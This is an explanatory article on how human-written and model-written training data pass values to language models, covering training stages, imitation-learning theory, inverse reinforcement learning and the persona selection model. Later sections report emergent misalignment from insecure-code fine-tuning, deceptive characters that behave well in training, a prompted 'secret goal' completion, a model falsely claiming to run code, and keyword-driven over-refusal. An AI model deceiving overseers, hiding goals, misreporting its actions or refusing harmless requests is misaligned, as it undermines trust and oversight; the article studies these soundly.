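# How human-generated training data passes values to AI models

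## How human writing and judgements are used to train a model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by giving it examples and adjusting the parameters until its predictions fit the examples. People supply much of the training material. Some wrote web pages and books for their own readers, some write example answers on request, and some compare two answers and mark the better one. All of this material reflects what the people who produced it approve of, and training can pass some of those preferences on to the model.

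Researchers describe the result of this training as the model's values, meaning consistent tendencies to favour some outcomes or positions over others that show in what the model says, chooses or does. A model can have values in this sense whether or not it has inner experience.

### Pretraining: text written for other readers

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a vast body of text. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

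$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the document, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that token. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to what the author wrote.

In a simplified example, a model predicts the next word after "Maya found a wallet on the bus and", and only "returned" or "kept" can follow. The model starts with a probability of 0.40 for "returned" and 0.60 for "kept". If the document continues with "returned", the loss at that word is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower this loss, which makes "returned" more probable and "kept" less probable. A fairly large step might bring the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, with a loss of about 0.60. A document in which Maya kept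 the wallet would shift the probabilities the other way.

Over many documents, these updates move the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text. If 70 of every 100 comparable passages have the finder return the wallet, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "returned" a probability of 0.70. The formula doesn't measure whether returning a wallet is the better act. The probability also depends on the rest of the document, so it can be much lower if the passage introduces Maya as a pickpocket. Because the model uses the same parameters for every sentence, an update on wallets also shifts predictions about lost phones or a cashier's mistake. In this way, many small examples can add up to something like a norm.

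The Olmo 3 model family from the Allen Institute for AI is a convenient example because its training data is public and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage. The pretraining text contains about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76% of it, academic PDFs nearly 14% and computer code 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%.

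Developers also use their own judgement when they choose the training text. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents, removed spam, adult content, duplicates and anything not in English, and kept 9.7 billion. After a classifier scored the remaining pages for quality, the team dropped the worst, repeated the best up to seven times, and gave science and software far more weight than they have on the web. The team tuned the mix to improve test scores, but these choices also determine whose writing the model imitates and how often.

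### Midtraining: the same loss on chosen documents

Midtraining uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but on different text. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The data lean towards code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions, with some general web text mixed in. Developers can also add documents about how they want the model to behave.

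Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and the share of text written directly by humans falls sharply at this stage. Sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic, meaning machine-generated, make up about 57% of the total. Much of this synthetic text is derived from human writing. For one dataset, the team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. This conversion probably preserves the facts in a comment better than its tone or argument. By contrast, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a 500-billion-token midtraining recipe made up mostly of natural software-engineering data.

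These two stages produce a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may output an answer or more questions, depending on what usually follows such a question in its training text.

### Post-training: example answers and comparisons

Post-training covers everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or fine-tuning on demonstrations. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it counts only the words of the answer. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. People supply the example answers, which show what a helpful, honest or tactful reply looks like.

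For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, the team used about 2.3 million such examples. Real users typed some of the prompts, and two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. One of the team's filters removed examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". The developers evidently thought that answers collected mainly to teach mathematics, coding and instruction following could also pass on values.

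In preference optimisation, a person only chooses between two answers to the same prompt. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely. Some methods first use these choices to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Others train on the pairs directly, using formulas that differ in how much they let the model change. Olmo 3 Think's preference data used no human judgements. For 200,000 prompts, the team took the preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected one from a model in the same family with about a fiftieth as many parameters. The team wanted the answers to differ in reasoning quality, but any difference in attitude between the two models also became part of the training signal.

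In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes two sources for the score. One is a reward model trained on human comparisons, so its scores reflect human preferences. The other is a fixed rule that compares the output with a reference answer, in which case people contribute little beyond the problem and its solution. Olmo 3 Think trained on roughly 105,000 prompts at this stage. Programs checked the mathematics and ran the code, while Qwen 3 32B graded open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1. The chat grades leave the most room for values to enter, because they rely on a model's judgement of what makes a good answer instead of a person's.

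### How much of the data people wrote

Training on model-written text, as Olmo 3 does, is common. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes fine-tuning data in general as mostly synthetic chat. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) points out that widely used preference datasets are often synthetic too, and scored by an off-the-shelf reward model. WildChat, a popular collection of real conversations, pairs human questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. The Olmo team included WildChat in the examples of good text used to train its quality classifier, so a chatbot's style had some influence on which human-written web pages were kept.

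*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl and is corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. The share was highest, at 27.5%, on small, little-linked sites and lowest, at 11.6%, on the most central ones. Overall, it had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. These rates imply a share of roughly 11% at the start of 2025, just after Olmo 3's main web crawl ends. The share in Olmo 3's training text is probably lower, because its team pooled 104 crawls, many of which predate ChatGPT.

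Some developers add synthetic text on purpose. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists synthetic text among the types. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a pretraining corpus made entirely of synthetic text, although pipelines of this kind commonly start from human sources such as Wikipedia. A trait that a model seems to have picked up from people may therefore come from the post-training of an older model that wrote some of its training text.

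### Three ways a text can carry a value

A text can carry a value by showing people who act on that value, no matter who wrote the text. The wallet sentence does this, as do most novels and news reports. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story completed by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he puts his ambition first by giving her a lukewarm reference. The story contains no statement that ambition matters more than friendship, but to produce it, a model has to represent what Linda and David each want and what David is prepared to do about it.

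Other texts state a value or argue for it, as sermons and editorials do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is one such text, written mainly for a model to read. It sets out how the company wants Claude to behave and gives reasons at length, because Anthropic expects a model given reasons to handle new situations better than one given only rules. Claude uses the constitution to generate training material: texts that help it learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might apply, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. A single human-written text can therefore reach a model as documents, demonstrations and comparisons.

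A text can also describe how a certain kind of agent behaves without telling a story or making an argument. Marks and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training included no examples of an assistant doing so. The sentence "AI systems resist being switched off" has the same form, but describes behavior more closely tied to values than answering in German is.

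Most documents mix the three, which can conflict. A corpus might contain frequent praise for people who return lost wallets and equally frequent descriptions of people keeping them. A model that fits this corpus well will praise returning wallets in essays and portray people keeping them in stories.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

Such a model has learned the norm, so it can report that most people approve of returning a wallet, and it can write both a sermon against stealing and a character who steals. Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author, who must understand what the characters want without wanting it too. Being disposed to act on a norm is a separate property, which shows only when the model's output is itself the decision, as when it is managing someone's accounts and finds money that belongs to somebody else.

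To predict human writing well, a model must be able to represent many different values, but the next-token loss does not determine which of them will guide it as an assistant. A prompt can roughly determine this. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation. Post-training makes the choice of values last by changing the model's parameters.

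Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution for Claude that training may leave the model with flawed values that nobody intended. It also warns that values that are merely imposed can fail under pressure or create a conflict between what a model believes and what it does. These are a developer's concerns rather than measurements, but they are relevant to how anyone should measure a model's values.

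### What researchers measure

One common measure starts from the stance of a single answer, meaning the position it takes on a contested question: support, neutral or oppose. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic $T$ as its average stance over many answers:

$$v_s(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(s)$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of answers that the model gives to questions on the topic, and $p_i(s)$ is the probability that answer number $i$ takes stance $s$. The formula gives a score for each stance, so a model that scores 0.6 for support, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose on immigration leans in favour of it. The team used 550 questions on 11 topics, drew five answers to each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify them. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and found 92% agreement. Because the scores are averages, equal scores for support and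 oppose may come from a model that answers at random or from one that reliably supports some policies within the topic and opposes others.

In the simpler forced-choice method, the researcher offers fixed options, often from an opinion poll, and records which one the model picks. Most earlier work on finished models used this method, which allows direct comparison with human respondents. But it also forces a choice from models that would ordinarily lay out both sides without choosing.

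Reward model scores are a third kind of evidence. When two answers differ in the value they express and in as little else as possible, the gap between their scores shows which value the reward model would push a model towards in training, but not how far the trained model would move.

The remaining measure is how the model behaves when it has a job and some tools, and acting on the value means giving something up. Anthropic's constitution describes such a case, in which Claude is partway through an assignment when it finds evidence that the business it is working for is running a massive fraud. Anthropic generally wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue, and not to take drastic action alone. Asking whether fraud is wrong would not distinguish a model that behaves this way from one that finishes the job without saying anything.

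## What the theory of imitation promises and leaves open

Pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations are both behaviour cloning, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces back to 1964. Engineers trained cars and robots this way long before large language models existed, and theorists have since worked out how closely a copy can match its demonstrator. Their results apply to all actions, including those that express values.

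The theory treats both the demonstrator and the learner as policies, which give the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The demonstrator is the whole population of writers whose text the model learns from.

### How closely a copy matches its source

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a limit on the error of behaviour cloning with the log loss, which is also the loss used in pretraining. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

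$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the lowest loss on the training data. $P^{\pi}$ is the distribution of complete documents that a policy $\pi$ produces, $n$ is the number of training documents, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the learner could have ended up with. $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each possible document $x$:

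$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

The squared distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no document in common.

A second inequality connects the theory to values. Suppose someone gives every complete text a score between 0 and 1. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the learner's average score can fall below the demonstrator's by at most $D_H$. Reversing the scale shows that it can't rise above it by more than that either. For example, the score could be 1 for a text that endorses returning lost property and 0 for any other. If the learner chooses among $10^{100}$ policies after seeing 100,000 documents, and $\delta$ is 1%, then $D_H$ is at most about 0.07. So if 70% of the demonstrator's texts endorse the norm, between 63% and 77% of the learner's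 do too. The proof doesn't depend on what the score measures, so the same limit applies to texts that endorse a prejudice.

The guarantee requires the training documents to be independent samples from one source, and it covers only new contexts from that source. It also assumes realizability, which means that one of the available policies matches the demonstrator exactly.

For a real language model, simply counting policies gives a limit too loose to be useful. A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion. With the 9.7 billion web documents that the Olmo 3 team kept, the limit on the squared distance is 16, eight times the largest value that the squared distance can have. Model flexibility can be measured more finely than by counting settings, but the theorem is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for estimating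 how faithful a particular model is.

### A faithful copy keeps the disagreement

With enough data, the bound shrinks towards zero and the learner approaches a perfect clone. A perfect clone copies a distribution, which can be very different from copying a consensus. If 70% of writers endorse a norm in some context, so do 70% of the clone's samples, whereas a majority vote among those writers would endorse it every time. If a company ran a thousand copies and each faced the decision once, about 300 would go against the majority.

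Whoever runs the model can shift this balance with a setting called temperature, $T$. The sampling program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the probabilities, and if a single token decides between endorsing and rejecting, the share of endorsements becomes

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

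At still lower temperatures it approaches 100%. The model then appears nearly unanimous on a question that divided the people it learned from.

But low temperature favours the most common token, which may not express the most common view. Suppose everyone who rejects the norm begins with "No", while those who endorse it split evenly among seven openings, such as "Yes" and "Certainly". "No" has a probability of 0.30 and each of the others 0.10. Squaring these gives 0.09 for "No" and 0.07 for the other seven combined, so endorsements fall from 70% to 44% of answers. Near zero temperature, almost every answer would begin with "No". A model's apparent position can therefore depend on how people phrase their views as well as on how many hold them.

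The 70% figure also describes a population of writers, whereas an individual writer who endorses a norm in one paragraph will usually endorse it in the next. To reproduce that consistency, a clone has to infer which character is speaking.

### When one mistake leads to another

During training, a clone predicts the next step of a human demonstration. In use, it continues from its own earlier steps, so a mistake changes the situation it faces next. Even a 1% chance of a mistake at each step gives about a 63% chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps ($1-0.99^{100}$).

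How much this costs depends on whether the learner can recover. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple derivation for a learner that never does. It has a probability $\varepsilon$ of a mistake at each of $H$ steps. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils that step and all later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. The expected loss is then

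$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \le \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}$$

A learner that has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers from a mistake loses about half a step on average in a 10-step task and about 37 steps in a 100-step task. The loss grows about seventyfold when the task becomes ten times as long. A learner that recovered immediately from every mistake would lose only one step in 100.

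Ross and Bagnell (2010) established this quadratic growth for behaviour cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. To remedy it, they proposed training over several rounds of practice, with control passing gradually from the expert to the learner, which gave better results on a racing game and Mario Bros. But practice doesn't always help. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, behaviour cloning loses at most on the order of $|S|H^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible situations and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. In the worst case no method improves on that order, even if the learner can ask the expert for advice as it goes along, because the learner has no information about what the expert would do in a situation that never came up in training.

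The same thing could happen with values. If the assistant is courteous in every example conversation, no example shows how it should continue after insulting someone. The model then has to rely on other text, in which people who have just been rude often stay rude.

The quadratic results seem to contradict the log-loss bound, which has no explicit length term, because the two rest on different assumptions. The calculation that gives 63% holds the error rate per step at 1%. Foster and colleagues instead limit the error over the whole document, so for a fixed limit, the error rate per step has to fall as documents get longer. This can happen because a transformer, the usual kind of language model, uses the same parameters at every step, so a longer document provides more evidence about them. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate rule for every step, which makes $\log|\Pi|$ grow in proportion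 to $H$.

For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues show that the learner's expected loss is at most

$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total score a task can earn. If each step can earn one point, $R$ equals $H$. If $\log|\Pi|$ also grows with $H$, multiplying the two brings back the old $H^2$.

Human writers do not always act the same way in the same situation. For such demonstrators, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $H^2$ when every step earns points, even if all steps share parameters. When a task gets a single score at the end, the number needed does not depend on its length, $H$. The theory is therefore more reassuring about how a conversation is judged overall than about harms that add up with every message.

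The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly matched the theory. Models trained to imitate a simulated walking figure and an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks. But performance got worse with length in a small language task, where a model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. The researchers think this happened because the expert became harder to represent as the sequences grew longer.

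Real models probably violate realizability, because no model of limited size can represent everything that shapes human writing. Writers also act on purposes and knowledge that never appear on the page. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even when the best available policy is within a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, next-token training can produce one whose squared distance is of the order of $\varepsilon^2H$. No training loss that adds up a separate loss for each token can remove this growth with $H$. They describe a method that avoids it, but the method requires an impractical amount of computation. Over a long answer, a model's values could therefore drift away from those of the writers it imitates even though it predicts each next word well.

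### The right action tied to the wrong cue

A learner can also copy an action correctly and get the reason for it wrong. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though most later work calls it causal confusion. Their example is a car that learns to drive from video of a human driver. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A model trained on the same video with the dashboard covered has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives well.

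To test this, de Haan and colleagues modified several Atari games to show the player's previous action as a number on the screen. On Pong, a clone given this number predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but scored lower when it played. They found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving simulator. Models given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than models without it, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

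A low prediction error on held-out human data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned why people act as they do. If human demonstrators refused to help with violent crimes, and most of the requests they refused contained words such as "bomb", a model could fit these examples by learning to refuse requests with those words. It would refuse to explain how to make a bath bomb, and would help with a violent plan described in milder language. On test questions resembling the training examples, its refusals would look the same as those of a model concerned for human life.

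De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as a remedy. Someone can switch the brake light on and off to see whether the expert's behaviour changes, or let the learner try different explanations and keep the one that earns the most reward. Nobody can intervene on a web page written ten years ago, but developers can write new demonstrations in which the suspected cue appears without the real reason, such as a harmless question that contains the word "bomb".

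Researchers are still looking for better remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with learners that repeat the demonstrator's last action, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human players looked to guide the learner to the relevant parts of the screen. Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models trained on human preferences also picked up the wrong causes, even with many comparisons.

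### Why conduct does not settle the goal behind it

An experiment can separate a brake light from a pedestrian because both are visible, but a person's goals aren't. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer those goals from the person's behaviour. It represents them as a reward function, which gives each action or outcome a score. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell pointed out that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything is one of them, because it scores all behaviour equally.

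Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally, but real people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, $p(R)$. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behavior.

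Suppose that Maya, who found a wallet in the earlier example, can only return it or keep it, and that she returns it. At least three accounts fit:

| Maya's goal | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Returning scores +1, keeping −1 | Chooses the higher score | Returns it |
| Returning scores −1, keeping +1 | Chooses the lower score | Returns it |
| Both score 0 | Returns wallets out of habit | Returns it |

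In the top two accounts, Maya has opposite goals and opposite ways of planning. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same conduct for every wallet she will ever find, and watching her longer can't show which is right. But if an engineer infers her goal and builds a machine to pursue it competently, the machine will return wallets under the top account and keep them under the middle one.

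Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this method fails to separate a goal from its opposite, because adding two minus signs to an account hardly makes it more complicated. They also argue that accounts like the one in the bottom row are simpler than any realistic description of human motives and biases. This second claim is a conjecture, and one objection is that a complicated account may still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. Even if that objection is right, choosing the simplest theory still fails to separate a goal from its opposite.

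This result limits what anyone can conclude about how a model will act in new situations. If two goals lead to the same conduct in all the training data, the data alone can't determine which will guide the model where the two call for different conduct. A model can still copy conduct, because behaviour cloning doesn't require working out a goal. Its values can also still be measured in the sense used here, since a consistent tendency shows in behaviour.

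### How far assumptions about people help

Still, people infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. People who see Maya return a wallet don't conclude that she wanted to keep it and planned badly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. In Maya's case, assuming that she cares about the outcome and usually acts on what she wants rules out all but the top row of the table.

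An observer can infer more about what people value by assuming more about how they choose. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, with an assumption of this kind, an observer can recover a person's reward function after seeing them act in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of concern for the future.

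But people also make systematic errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

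Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn such biases from data. They simulated people moving around a grid towards rewards, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and trained a neural network to imitate their planning. Assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks was not enough, because the account with both signs reversed still fitted. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the goals in some of the tasks. Learning the biases then worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases.

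The reply also depends on the assumptions being very nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse how far real behaviour can depart from an assumed model of human choice before the inferred reward function goes badly wrong. They conclude that very mild departures can lead to very large errors, and that real behaviour will depart at least slightly from any realistic model.

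The 70/30 split shows how a reasonable assumption can mislead. If an observer treats the 70% of finders who return wallets as the choices of one noisily rational person, the standard formula is

$$P(\text{return}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ measures how strongly the person prefers returning. A probability of 0.7 gives $d \approx 0.85$, a mild preference. But the same 70% could come from seven people who would always return a wallet and three who never would. In that group, nobody has the mild preference that the formula finds.

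Assumptions about rationality also don't determine which of several sensible motives a person has. Maya may return the wallet because she is honest, because she hopes for a reward, or because someone is watching. To tell these apart, an observer has to see what she does with a wallet when there is no reward and nobody else is around. Some later experiments use training data that fit two motives equally well to see which one a model adopts.

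In a July 2020 talk, Armstrong hoped that psychology research could eventually supply many of the missing assumptions, but said that it was not yet usable because it was "basically just text". That is less of an obstacle now, because language models learn from text. Novels, court reports and psychology papers often explain people's actions by their motives, so a model trained on them could work out why Maya returned the wallet, even if it would not do the same.

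## Learning to imitate many people and settling on one character

If 70% of people would return a lost wallet and the rest would keep it, a model that copied them faithfully would choose to return it in about 70% of samples. Chat assistants usually answer much more consistently. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training data, and post-training then makes it keep to one of them.

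### Working out who is writing

If the 70% arises because seven in ten writers always describe lost wallets being returned and the other three never do, the best prediction for the first wallet in a document is a 70% chance of return. For the next wallet, it is 100% if the first was returned and 0% if it wasn't. A model can therefore lower its loss by keeping track of what kind of person is writing.

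Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements (type A), a third believed a different set (type B), and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author but did not state the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets. A simple classifier predicted the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time.

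The network as a whole held neither set of beliefs. Andreas argues that if a model learns from authors who disagree, only the authors it imitates can have beliefs, and there is no reason to expect the model to have any of its own. The same reasoning applies to values.

Real text is much messier than this encyclopedia, but Andreas describes a similar result from Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Liking a product is an attitude, though far from a moral outlook, and the network learned to represent it from predicting text alone.

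### The persona selection model

Several other writers developed this idea. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Shanahan and colleagues described chatbot conversation as role play in 2023. *the void* (2025), by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, applied the distinction to AI assistants and argued that their character is under-determined, partly because developers teach the assistant to think of itself as a text predictor. Marks and colleagues, who do not claim that the basic idea is original, named it the persona selection model and collected evidence for it.

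In their account, pretraining teaches the model to imitate the personas in its training text, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and real and fictional AI systems. To get an assistant, developers format the input as a conversation between a user and a character called the Assistant. The model then writes what such a character would probably say, as it would when continuing any other script.

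Each post-training example makes one answer more likely, and also makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. Most of the examples show someone knowledgeable, polite and helpful, so characters who would answer differently become less likely. Every later conversation has the same format, so the same character keeps appearing. This would explain how a model trained on text full of disagreement can produce a consistent assistant.

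Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant character from the network that generates its text. People can discuss the Assistant's goals without attributing any to the network, just as they can discuss Hamlet's goals without supposing that Hamlet exists.

The characters a model can learn to imitate now include earlier chatbots. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that if training on an answer teaches a model to be the kind of character who would give that answer, then training on millions of an older model's answers teaches the new model to resemble the older one.

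### What one bad act implies about character

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how one example can change the whole character. Suppose that the Assistant could be either conscientious ($C$) or malicious ($M$), and that pretraining and earlier post-training have left probabilities of 95% and 5%. A new training example shows the Assistant doing something bad, $b$, such as slipping a security hole into a user's program. A conscientious character would do this 2% of the time, perhaps by accident, and a malicious one 60% of the time. Then

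$$P(M\mid b)=\frac{P(b\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(b\mid M)\,P(M)+P(b\mid C)\,P(C)}=\frac{0.60\times0.05}{0.60\times0.05+0.02\times0.95}\approx0.61$$

The probability of the malicious character has risen from 5% to about 61%, and another independent example of the same kind would raise it to about 98%. A malicious character would also do harm in other ways, so the model's answers should get worse on subjects unrelated to programming. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour, fits this pattern. If the user had asked for the security hole, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, so the probability of the malicious one would stay near 5%. Inoculation prompting, which adds such a request to the training examples, relies on this.

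The same arithmetic shows a limit of training on good behaviour. As in the example of Maya's motives, a deceptive character who behaves well during training gives the same answers as an honest one, so no number of good answers changes the odds between them. A comment on *the void* makes the same point, that many characters, some of them deceptive, would never produce a bad answer in training, and that the pretraining text influences which one the model ends up with.

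The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has shown that training carries out this calculation. Marks and colleagues judge that the strict view, in which fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

The result also depends on which characters are available. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. Suppose the starting probabilities are 80% for conscientious, 15% for careless and 5% for malicious, and the careless character also leaves a security hole 60% of the time. One bad example then raises the probability of the careless character to 66% and that of the malicious one to only 22%. Broad harm would still become more likely, but by much less than if there were no careless character. Unless researchers estimate such probabilities before an experiment, they can fit the theory to a wide range of results afterwards.

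### What assistants' behaviour shows

Marks and colleagues look for ways that assistants resemble characters from text without having been trained to. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

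These slips show that the Assistant's responses draw on writing by and about people, but they don't show that the model learned human values from that writing. Almost everyone who explains sugar cravings writes "our ancestors", so a model that only copied common phrases would write it too. Copying doesn't explain the blazer as easily, because it is an invented detail that suits a human shopkeeper.

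Expressions of emotion are better evidence, since some go against what training rewards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Claude models express distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful material. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward this, and think the model is predicting how a person would react in the Assistant's position.

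Fictional AIs seem to influence models too. The researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have taught that goal, but an AI obsessed with paperclips is a common example in writing about dangerous AI. The model evidently drew on this familiar character to complete the sentence. This isn't evidence that Claude has a secret goal, because the researchers' words already implied that it had one.

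Assistants also do things that no ordinary person would. Some have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called "3 + 5 = 8" incorrect and then correct in the same answer. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited skill as an author, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the theory and inhuman behaviour can always be attributed to the network's limited skill.

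### What the network's internal activity shows

Evidence from inside the network avoids some of these problems. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the assistant made from it, so post-training seems to leave most of the concepts in place.

Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues, who found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that respond when people in ordinary text show those traits. When the researchers strengthened one of these features, the Assistant's answers showed that trait. The network apparently uses the same concept of sarcasm for the Assistant as for a sarcastic person in a novel. This evidence is stronger than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly.

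Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant made models respond as if they were not AI assistants, and emotional conversations could have a similar effect without any intervention. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training therefore appears to have selected a kind of character that the model could already imitate.

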